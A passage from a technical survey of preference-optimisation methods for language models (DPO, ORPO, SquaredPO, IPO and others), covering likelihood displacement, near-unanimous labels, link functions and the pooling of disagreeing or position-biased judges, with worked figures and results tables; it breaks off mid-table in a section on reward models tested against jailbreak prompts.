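If both log-likelihoods fall by c, DPO's margin stays the same, but the margin with f below 1 shrinks by β(1 − f)c. With f above 1, the same fall increases the margin, so training can reduce the loss indefinitely by making both responses less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

In their measurements on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, the gradients of W and L overlapped positively in 71.4% of held-out pairs. With f set to 0.95, the average likelihood per token of held-out preferred responses was 0.22, compared with 0.05 after DPO. Lower values of f raised W further but left more pairs with a negative DPO margin.

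The improvement in the models' answers was much smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that a language model grades from 1 to 10, the Llama model scored 6.51 with DPO and at best 6.74 with a fixed f. Three of the ten fixed values tested scored higher than DPO with the Llama model, and none did with a Qwen model. Yang and colleagues report clearer gains in head-to-head comparisons, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and rated closeness to it, which favours a model that gives such answers a high likelihood.

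Hong and colleagues' 2024 ORPO paper compares log-ratio and log-odds training, as described earlier. It bases its conclusion on the rejected responses, so it provides little evidence about whether using odds keeps W from losing likelihood.

Their experiments with λ, the weight of ORPO's preference term, are more informative on this point. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values:

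| λ | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further |

All three runs used log-odds for the contrast, so log-odds alone do not prevent displacement. ORPO's fine-tuning term pushes W upwards with a constant strength of 1, and a larger λ makes this term weaker relative to the contrast. For the earlier pair with likelihoods of 0.61 and 0.37, the total push on W is about 25 times the push on L at λ = 0.1, 6 times at 0.5 and 4 times at 1.0. But λ = 1.0 doesn't always lower W's likelihood. In another run with that value, which trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, it rose about as much as under fine-tuning alone.

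On MT-Bench, the model trained with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.1 in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, and better in humanities, STEM and roleplay. This fits the idea that displacement hurts most when only one answer is right, but two runs are not enough to separate the effect of displacement from other effects of a larger λ.

*AlphaPO* varied α, which controls the shape of the score, from −2 to 2 on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with all other settings fixed. W fell most when α was close to 0, where the method is the same as SimPO, and least at the two extremes. The margins were also smaller at the extremes, as expected when gradients vanish for most pairs. Little displacement can therefore just mean that the preferences had little effect on the model.

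Slightly positive values of α gave the best benchmark results. They lowered W less than SimPO did, but more than α = 2 did. For Llama 3 and Mistral, their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were, in relative terms, 7% to 10% higher than SimPO's and 15% to 50% higher than DPO's. For Gemma 2, the rate was 74.1%, close to SimPO's 73.7%. Part of the gain may come from tuning an additional setting, but the results are still evidence against treating the smallest fall in W as the best outcome.

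**SquaredPO.** Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement partly to the penalty from which the contrast is derived. DPO's loss contains only responses in the dataset, so it also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to the likelihoods of those responses. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in the dataset, the best model for this objective gives every response in the dataset at most 0.37 times its reference likelihood. For the penalty that Huang and colleagues used, the limit is 0.57.

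Pipano and colleagues choose a penalty that raises the limit to 1. With z = P/P_ref, the score becomes (log z)/z. The score peaks at z = 2.7 and then declines, so raising W's likelihood beyond 2.7 times its reference value reduces the margin. When a response is less likely than under the reference model, its score falls much faster than log z. Training therefore pushes strongly to restore W after a fall, and a modest drop in L can produce a large margin.

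They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and compared its summaries with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates:

| Epochs | DPO | z + log z (Huang and colleagues) | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

W still fell under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Among preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 36% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO. The new contrast clearly limits the damage from long training. There is less evidence that it helps a model learn preferences, since SquaredPO never got far above 50%, although Pipano and colleagues did not tune its settings. They prove that a limit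 of at least 1 is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

### What to log and what to look for

The basic measurements are the separate log-likelihoods of W and L, recorded from the first step on both training pairs and a fixed set of held-out pairs. Logging both whole-response and per-token values helps, because an average over pairs of different lengths can hide changes in the short ones. The share of pairs in which W has fallen below its starting log-likelihood is also useful, because a few large falls can dominate the mean. If the training code logs DPO's implicit rewards, a negative reward for W means that W is less likely than under the reference model.

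Checking only the first and last values can miss a reversal. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the reward of W under DPO rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes two other patterns in a small Pythia model. In "squeezing", W and L both lose likelihood while probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely. In "valley collapse", responses that were already unlikely lose a disproportionate amount of likelihood.

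| Pattern in the log | Why it matters | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| W and L both fall, L faster | Other responses are gaining | Sample answers and read what has replaced W |
| W and L both rise, W faster | Rejected responses are becoming more common | Act on it if L is unsafe |
| W rises, then falls | Training may have gone on too long | Compare earlier checkpoints |
| W stays near its ceiling while L keeps falling | Further margin comes almost entirely from suppression | Stop earlier or raise β |
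| W and L fall while the model's favourite answer gains | Probability is concentrating on a few outputs | Check the variety of sampled answers |
| W and L barely move | Gradients may have vanished | Check the loss factor and the slopes |

When the answer is a single token, the probability that W loses must go to other tokens, and one can list the tokens that gain. A long response has too little likelihood to trace in this way. In the GPT-2 log, W had a likelihood of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷ after the first epoch, so its later decline freed almost no probability. The important question is whether similar responses declined with it. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, no single refusal text was likely, but refusals as a group made up about three quarters of Llama's answers before training and one third afterwards. Detecting such a change requires sampling answers at several checkpoints and counting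 how many belong to each group.

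## Handling near-unanimous preferences

Training can keep enlarging a margin for a long time, so the developer also needs to decide how large it should become. That depends on the preference probability q, the chance that a judge prefers W to L, and on how the loss turns q into a target. DPO in effect uses the log-odds of q, where the odds are those of the judge's preference and differ from the odds in ORPO.

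### The Psi objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put RLHF, DPO and their own method, IPO, into a single objective. It contains a function Ψ (psi) of the preference probability, which can be any function that never decreases. Training maximises

average of Ψ(q(y over y′)) − β · (KL divergence from the reference model),

where y is a response from the model in training and y′ is a response from a fixed source, such as the model that wrote the dataset.

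Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(q(y over y′)) over the comparison responses y′. The objective then has the same form as RLHF's, with g(y) as the reward, so the earlier formula for the best model applies with g in place of r. As in the derivation of DPO, Z cancels between W and L. This leaves the log-ratio margin h, which is DPO's margin before multiplication by β:

h = log( P(W)/P_ref(W) ) − log( P(L)/P_ref(L) ) = ( g(W) − g(L) ) / β.

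Suppose Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract the value for L from the value for W, so the optimum is h = (r(W) − r(L))/β, the same as for RLHF and DPO.

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name, so g(y) is the average probability that y beats a comparison response. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with this win probability as the reward. IPO applies the identity only to the judge's preference and still compares the likelihoods of W and L by their log-ratio.

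### Two responses at a penalty strength of 0.1

If W and L are the only possible responses, g(W) − g(L) is log(q/(1 − q)) under log-odds and q − 0.5 under the identity, however often each response appears in the comparisons. Dividing by β gives the log-ratio margin of the best model:

| Preference probability | Log-odds, β = 0.1 | Identity, β = 0.1 | Identity, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
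| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| 0.999 | 69 | 4.99 | 19.96 |
| 1 | Infinite | 5 | 20 |

If the reference model gives both responses the same likelihood, a margin of 4.9 makes W about 130 times as likely as L, and a margin of 46 makes it about 10²⁰ times as likely. Raising the preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 23 to the margin under log-odds but only 0.09 under the identity. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.91 also adds 23 under log-odds, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues doubt that the two changes deserve equal weight.

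Part of the gap between the columns is due to scale. Near q = 0.5, log-odds rise four times as fast as q, so dividing β by 4 for the identity corrects for this. The last column shows that the identity and log-odds then give similar margins for preferences up to about 80%, but no choice of β makes them agree beyond that.

### How IPO learns from single labels

A dataset does not contain average win probabilities, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had to find a loss that needs only the recorded winners. They began with the squared difference between h and its target, (g(W) − g(L))/β. They then proved that replacing g(W) − g(L) with a single label, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, changes the expected loss only by a constant. Counting each pair in both orders gives

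½ [ (h − 1/β)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + a constant.

Every recorded pair has the same target, 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. If 80 of 100 judges prefer W, 80 labels pull h towards +5 and 20 towards −5. The squared error is smallest at the average of these targets, which is 3, as in the table. With the same labels, the logistic loss is smallest at the log-odds divided by β, or 13.9.

The proof that IPO has the same optimum as the identity objective requires both responses in a pair to come independently from the same source. Pairs made from the best and worst of five samples, which Meng and colleagues used in some SimPO experiments, break this condition. IPO will still run on such pairs, but its optimum no longer matches that of the identity objective.

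Published formulas also differ in scale. Raheja and Pochhi write the loss as (βh − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β, twice the original value. They also use the name ΨPO for a function of DPO's margin instead of a function of the preference probability.

### Why unanimous labels defeat the penalty

For a pair with preference probability q, the expected DPO loss is

−q · log σ(βh) − (1 − q) · log σ(−βh).

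The first term falls as h grows and the second rises, so the loss is lowest where σ(βh) = q. The labels in favour of L therefore keep the margin finite. If q is 1, the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as h grows. The best model then never writes L, whether β is 0.1 or 100, because an infinite reward difference outweighs any penalty.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every pair in them appears unanimous. Collecting a few more labels per pair only partly solves this, because five judges who each prefer W with probability 0.8 will all choose W about a third of the time.

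*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits Ford (1957) with the exact condition for finite estimates. However the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. A single labelled pair fails this condition because the loser has never beaten the winner. Three items meet it if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, since each has then won and lost.

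Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the failure with three responses and one label for each pair: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. DPO converged to always choosing A at every penalty strength they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. For example, if the reference model is equally likely to give each response and β is 1, IPO's loss is lowest when the model chooses A 45% of the time, B 32% and C 23%.

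Another experiment was meant to show that DPO eliminates a response, C, with no recorded wins. The printed dataset contains only "A beats B" and "B beats A", so neither loss would change C's logit. A pair is probably missing from the paper. The claim is correct for any response that has lost at least once and never won. Such responses are common when there are many responses and few labels.

RLHF starts from the same labels, but developers regularise the reward model. This incidentally keeps its rewards finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, a point that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats. In practice, stopping training early provides some restraint. All pairs also share the model's parameters, so opposing labels on similar prompts partly limit how far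 training pushes any one preference.

### What β does when there is no finite target

With unanimous labels, the point where a DPO run stops depends on the size of its updates, which β also affects. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates β's two roles. As a preference scale, β is the KL penalty's strength divided by the noise in the judges' choices, and it sets the margin that fits a given q. As an optimisation scale, β multiplies the gradient with respect to h, and the size of this gradient is β/2 at the start of training.

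A smaller β should let the model move further from the reference, but it also weakens every update. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, as the usual reading of β predicts. But at β = 0.0005 the model barely moved. The common optimiser AdamW rescales gradients, which hides the weakening at ordinary values of β.

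Dividing the loss by β removes the extra factor without changing which model is best, and makes losses comparable between runs. In one pair of ordinary DPO runs with different β and learning rates, the validation losses were almost identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. Anyone choosing β by the lowest validation loss would have missed these differences. The normalised loss does not solve the problem of unanimous labels, though, because it still has no finite minimum.

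Kruzhilov notes that β has the opposite effect on update size in IPO, where the starting gradient is 1/β, so a small β makes updates larger. This is true of the plain squared error, but the loss published by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiplies that error by β, so its starting gradient is 1 for every β.

### The case for log-odds

Log-odds fit a coherent model of choice in which each response has a reward and judges compare rewards with some random noise. Under this model, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If 80% of judges prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds, each 4 to 1, multiply to 16 to 1, so about 94% should prefer A to C. Probabilities do not add this way, since two steps of 30 points above 50% would give 110%.

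Additivity also means that the target margin between W and L does not depend on the other responses in the comparisons, as it does under the identity. Suppose 60% of judges prefer W to L, and a third response, C, loses to W 99% of the time and to L 98.5% of the time. If W and L are the only comparison responses, IPO's margin at β = 0.1 is 1.0. If 90% of the comparison responses are C, W and L both win almost always, and the margin shrinks to 0.14. The log-odds margin is 4.1 in both cases. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence on sampling using IPO's exact solution.

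All of this assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes violations of this assumption as a less studied limitation of DPO. IPO doesn't make this assumption. Its target is the average chance of winning, which has a clear meaning even when preferences are cyclic (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A).

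When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, DPO no longer maximises the average log-odds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in two groups. The average log-odds are higher for one group, largely because of a single 98% preference, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are higher for the other. This happens because the best fit reproduces each response's average win probability. If the pairs are drawn independently, DPO's rewards therefore rank the responses in the same order as IPO's, though the gaps between the rewards differ.

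Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give another example, with four responses. One beats each of the others 75% of the time, and IPO prefers it. They report that DPO at β = 0.1 instead chose a response that wins one comparison 99% of the time and loses each of the other two 75% of the time. If every pair appears equally often, though, the DPO loss is lowest when the consistent winner is ranked first, so the reported choice probably reflects uneven sampling or unfinished training.

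*Preference learning made easy* (2025) adds that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, all the functions in its win-rate family lead to the same best response. Under that model, the choice of Ψ matters because it determines how much weight winning more often gets relative to staying close to the reference model.

### The case for plain probabilities

The main argument for the identity is that a bounded reward cannot overwhelm the penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as a reason for using IPO.

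Plain probabilities are also less sensitive to small errors near certainty. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers a dataset in which A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats B 67% of the time. But two trained models can each estimate A's chance of beating C to within about one percentage point of 99%, yet one can put A's chance of beating B at 96% and the other at 50%.

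The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is sometimes important. If judges prefer L only when W contains a dangerous mistake, it is the difference between one such mistake in 100 and one in 1,000, yet the identity gives the two probabilities almost the same value. This is a good argument for log-odds if someone has measured the difference. But a hundred judges would be unanimous 37% of the time at 0.99 and 90% of the time at 0.999, so even a hundred labels per pair distinguish the two poorly, and one label cannot distinguish them at all.

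Bounded targets also have drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO cannot correct a pair that the reference model misorders by a log-ratio larger than the target. If the reference model makes L 3,000 times as likely as W, the log-ratio is −8. Adding IPO's target of 5 raises it to −3, which still leaves L about 20 times as likely. Gaps of this size are common between whole responses of different lengths. Lowering β raises the target, but it also loosens the penalty on every other pair.

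IPO's squared error also pulls back pairs whose margin has passed the target, and Fan and colleagues found that a similar pull did great damage in their own squared loss. A bounded margin also does not rule out likelihood displacement, because IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out.

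A loss can have a finite target without using the identity function. cDPO, which Kruzhilov includes in a comparison of methods, keeps the logistic loss but treats each label as wrong with a small probability. With an assumed error rate of 10% and β = 0.1, its target for a unanimous pair is 22. One label per pair does not show that a preference is nearly certain, so some finite target is easy to justify. The choice between cDPO's 22 and IPO's 5 still depends on the data and on β.

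It also helps to record how much better the winning response is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds to the logistic loss a squared distance between the reward difference and the difference in the responses' ratings. If the ratings differ by 2 and their noise has a variance of 1, the best reward difference for a single label is 2.1, whereas with the logistic loss alone it is infinite. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a family of models for comparisons in which a judge grades how much better one response is than the other. In the normal-curve case, the loss reduces to half the squared distance between the reward difference and the judge's grade.

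### Other links between reward and preference

The link is the curve that turns a reward difference into a preference probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve, σ. Thurstone's older model uses the cumulative normal curve, Φ, which follows if the noise in judges' comparisons is normally distributed. With Φ, the loss becomes −log Φ(βh).

| Scaled margin, βh | Logistic loss | Normal-curve loss |
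|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| −5 | 5.0 | 15 |
| −10 | 10 | 53 |

Kruzhilov shows that on badly misranked pairs, the normal-curve loss grows with the square of the margin, while the logistic loss grows in proportion to it. Some of the difference is scale, because the normal curve is 1.6 times as steep at zero. With the slopes matched, the normal-curve loss at a margin of −10 is still about 22, compared with 10 for the logistic loss. The normal curve gives a large upset almost no probability, so a single mislabelled pair can have a very large effect on training, which makes the curve a risky choice for noisy labels. It also does not solve the problem of unanimity. At β = 0.1, preference probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give margins of 23 and 31, but a probability of 1 still gives an infinite margin.

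A wrong link can harm training. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested reinforcement-learning methods on simulated preferences with a linear link. Most methods that assumed a logistic link did much worse than when the assumption was correct. The paper's proposed method, which uses only the sign of the estimated value difference, performed about the same in both cases.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) leaves the link unspecified for preference losses like DPO's. The method assumes only that q = F(h) for some increasing function F, and that the class of models being trained contains the best model under the penalty. DPO is the special case F(h) = σ(βh).

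With three or more responses and a rich enough set of comparisons, the data determine the margins up to a common scale, even if the curve is unknown. This is because the margins have to add up, so h between A and C equals h between A and B plus h between B and C. Stretching some margins more than others would break this rule. With only two responses, there is no such constraint, and the margin can't be learned without knowing the curve. The developer sets the common scale after training, by choosing how far the final model may be from the reference model and blending the two models' logits to match (an approximation for text written token by token).

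Kallus proposes three ways to train the model. The first alternates between fitting the best increasing curve to the labels and updating the model. The second estimates the curve by smoothing the labels over pairs with similar margins. The third, and simplest, applies the logistic loss to the sum of two pairs' margins, h₁ + h₂, over all combinations of pairs, without estimating a curve.

In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs and ten possible responses, all three methods did well when the true link was logistic. As the true link moved further from logistic, DPO got worse, the smoothing method did best throughout, and the sum-of-margins method lost much of its advantage. A small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results, except that the sum-of-margins method was the most stable. Because a reward model and a chosen link generated the labels in that test, it can show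 what happens when the assumed link is wrong, but it can't measure how far real judges depart from the logistic curve.

If every pair has only one label, the sum-of-margins loss also keeps falling as the margins grow, because leaving the link unspecified does not supply opposing labels. The separate scaling step helps more here because it lets the developer limit the distance from the reference model directly instead of relying on β during training.

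## Pooling judges who disagree

A preference probability is an average over judges. When judges differ, the log-odds of that average are not the average of the judges' log-odds, so a reward fitted to everyone's labels can misrepresent individual judges' preferences. Epidemiologists call a closely related effect the noncollapsibility of the odds ratio.

### Two groups and their total

Suppose researchers assign a treatment at random within two groups of equal size, and it raises the probability of recovery in both.

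| | Without treatment | With treatment | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Both groups | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.44 | 2.33 |

The treatment multiplies the odds by 9 in each group but by only 5.44 when the groups are pooled. No weighted average of the two groups' odds ratios can give 5.44, because both are 9.

The pooled risk ratio, by contrast, is a weighted average of 5 and 1.8. Each group's weight is its share of the people who would have had the outcome without treatment (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019, *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*). With 100 people in each group, 10 in group A and 50 in group B would have recovered without treatment, so the pooled risk ratio is (10 × 5 + 50 × 1.8)/60 ≈ 2.33.

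Confounding can also distort a pooled figure, for example if most of the treated people came from group B. Random assignment rules that out here, so the fall from 9 to 5.44 has another cause. Greenland, Robins and Pearl stressed the difference between confounding and noncollapsibility in a 1999 paper, which Pearce (2026) cites in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*.

### Why the pooled odds ratio is smaller

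*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) traces the effect to the function that turns a person's probability without treatment into their probability with it. For an odds ratio of 9, this function is 9p/(1 + 8p). It turns 0.1 into 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.9, as in the table. It turns the average baseline of 0.3 into 0.79, but the average of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.7. The function curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of its outputs is lower than its output at the average input.

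For a risk ratio, the function multiplies p by a constant. Its graph is a straight line, so averaging before or after the multiplication gives the same result. A function based on odds has to curve, because a straight line would produce probabilities above 1 or below 0.

The effect is larger when people differ more. In an example from Daniel and colleagues, baseline probabilities range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 depending on a personal characteristic. The treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10, but the odds ratio for the whole population is about 1.6.

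Both figures are correct. The 9 is the odds ratio for a person whose group is known, and the 5.44 is the odds ratio for the population. Collecting more data would not make them equal. Daniel and colleagues compare them to apples and oranges, and note that each further characteristic included in the analysis gives yet another odds ratio. Doi's group was therefore right to say that noncollapsibility is not a bias, but anyone who mistakes one of these odds ratios for another will misjudge the effect.

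Pearce thinks the problem is usually small. In his example, an exposure doubles the risk of a disease from 20% to 40% in men and from 10% to 20% in women. The odds ratios are 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women. The pooled odds ratio is 2.43, while a standard adjusted average is 2.50. He explains that each new case adds one to the numerator of the odds and removes one from the denominator, so the people left in the denominator are no longer evenly divided between the groups. The gap is large only if the odds are high in some subgroup. If both baselines in the table were a hundred times smaller and each group's odds ratio stayed at 9, the pooled odds ratio would be 8.9. This seldom protects preference data, because on many pairs the probabilities lie well away from 0 and 1.

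### One reward for many judges

Suppose half of the judges prefer W to L with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.6. Their log-odds are 4.60 and 0.41, which average 2.50. In a dataset that mixes their labels, the preference probability is 0.795 and its log-odds are 1.36. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the mixture therefore gives W only about half the advantage that the judges give it on average. Whenever all the judges lean the same way, the pooled log-odds are closer to zero than the average, because the sigmoid function curves downwards above zero. (In the medical table the groups had the same effect and different baselines, whereas these judges differ in the effect itself, but the same curvature is at work.)

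A smaller β could undo the shrinkage for a single pair, but the shrinkage differs across pairs. Suppose half of the judges follow rewards of 8, 4 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half choose at random. Then A beats B 74% of the time, B beats C 74% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the two 74% rates would imply that A beats C 89% of the time.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of different Bradley–Terry models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that fitting a single model to such a mixture gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pooled preference probabilities. In the example, if each pair appears equally often, the fitted model has a reward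 gap of 0.74 per step, although the judges' average gap is 2. It predicts 68% for neighbouring responses and 81% for A over C, which doesn't match the pooled probability for any of the three pairs.

Uneven shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which A is the best response and C the worst, but judges notice the difference between B and C most easily. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. Most judges prefer the better response in every pair, yet the fitted reward ranks B above A. This happens because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

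Xing also analyzed data from 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle moved some people's log-odds six times as much as others'. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, he rejected the hypothesis that any single set of scores explains the results (p = 0.008). But the best Bradley–Terry fit lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and mixing different prompts could also have caused the misfit.

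Whether the pooled reward is too small depends on what it is meant to measure. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a population of judges. Each judge always makes the same choice on a given pair but has personal biases, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution across judges. Under these assumptions, the pooled log-odds equal the reward difference, in units set by the spread of the judges' biases.

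Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough for picking the best response, but when training includes a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap determines how far the policy moves, so shrinking the gaps has much the same effect as increasing β.

### A judge that favours the first response

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and these often favour whichever response they see first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *OSCAR* how much this lowers a judge's apparent sensitivity, which is how much an extra unit of quality in a response adds to the log-odds that the judge chooses it. The two groups being pooled here are one judge's two display orders, rather than different judges.

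Let x be the quality advantage of one response over the other, a the judge's true sensitivity, and b the strength of its position preference. The judge chooses the response with probability σ(ax + b) when it comes first and σ(ax − b) when it comes second. Let D be the probability of choosing the first response minus the probability of choosing the second when they are equally good, so that σ(b) = (1 + D)/2. The result follows in three steps:

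1. If both orders are equally common, the average probability is m(x) = ½[σ(ax + b) + σ(ax − b)], which is 0.5 when x is 0.
2. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ). At x = 0 both terms therefore have the slope a · (1 + D)/2 · (1 − D)/2, and so does their average, which makes the slope of m equal to a(1 − D²)/4.
3. Dividing by m(1 − m), which is 1/4, converts this into the slope of the log-odds, a(1 − D²).

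A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity falls to 36% of the true value. Suppose one response is better by 0.5 in log-odds. The judge chooses it 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% of the time when it comes second. The average over the two orders is 54.6%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.18. The better quality multiplies the odds by 1.65 within each order, but it multiplies the odds calculated from the average by only 1.20, just as the pooled odds ratio in the medical table was smaller than the separate ones.

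The factor 1 − D² is exact only for responses of nearly equal quality, but Liu and colleagues prove that the fitted sensitivity is too low for any set of quality gaps. Their proof is for two display orders. The derivation extends to a group of judges who share a sensitivity but have different fixed leanings. If p is a judge's probability of choosing a given response, the factor becomes

1 − (variance of p across judges) / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

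where p̄ is the average of p.

A common remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the two verdicts. This removes the favouritism, since equally good responses now score 0.5, but the averaged verdict is m(x), which still has the shallow slope. On one dataset, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity after averaging was 54% of the value from a model with a position term, and gemma-3n-E4B's was 71%. The loss was small for most judges, with the median at 93%. Unbalanced orders reduce the measured sensitivity further. With a true sensitivity of 1 and b = 1, the formula gives 0.79 for balanced orders, while showing the better response first only 40% of the time gave 0.53.

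The same dataset contains verdicts from 18 judges on 990 questions. Liu and colleagues used 594 questions to estimate each judge's position preference and the quality of the competing models, then fitted the judges' sensitivities on 198 held-out questions, with and without the position preference. Three judges had no usable ratio between the two sensitivities. Of the other 15, 14 had a higher sensitivity with position included, and Llama-4-Scout's rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

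The ratio of the two sensitivities followed 1 − D² closely. The correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 3% higher than predicted. This shows that the approximation works at realistic quality gaps and that position preferences carry over to new questions. The corrected sensitivities may still differ from the true ones, because both fits assume a logistic curve.

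The remedy that works is to give each judge its own position term, which requires recording the order in which the responses appeared. The full OSCAR model also has terms for response length and for judges that favour models from their own family. Across four datasets with 65,208 judgements, the position term alone lowered the log loss (a penalty for poor probability forecasts) on held-out questions by 14% to 23%.

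On three of the four datasets, the correction changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. On MT-Bench, the top model changed from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes. That comparison covers only six models and one swap, and the log loss for predicting the human votes improved only from 0.569 to 0.560. The improvement in held-out prediction is stronger evidence.

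Some judges really do have low sensitivity. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in over 99% of judgements on swapped pairs, so its verdicts contain almost no information about quality. Its sensitivity in the held-out test was zero even with the position term included.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge followed or an irrational lapse.

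In their example, users of an assistant for college applicants say whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and mildly prefer other content, with log-odds of −1 for the grant information, while the other 20% need it badly and have log-odds of +10. The average reward difference is +1.2 in favour of the information, but the pooled preference probability is only 0.42, so a reward model learns to score responses higher when they leave it out.

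As in the earlier comparison of DPO with IPO, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average probability of winning. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this ranking with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives extreme preferences less weight than averaging rewards would. This rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's reward, the ranking usually agrees with the ranking by average reward. But in general, no method can recover even the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone, however many there are.

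DPO can also favour a compromise that few people want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so DPO ranks it first.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a model for everyone should aim for the average reward. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, and they prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on these constants. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Log-odds are also an imperfect measure of how much a judge cares, because they measure how consistently the judge chooses. A careful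 judge with mild preferences can have larger log-odds than a hurried judge with strong ones.

The effect appears in HH-RLHF, where judges labelled half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the two halves combined. They then tested each model on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and measured how often it scored such an answer above a safe one.

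| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
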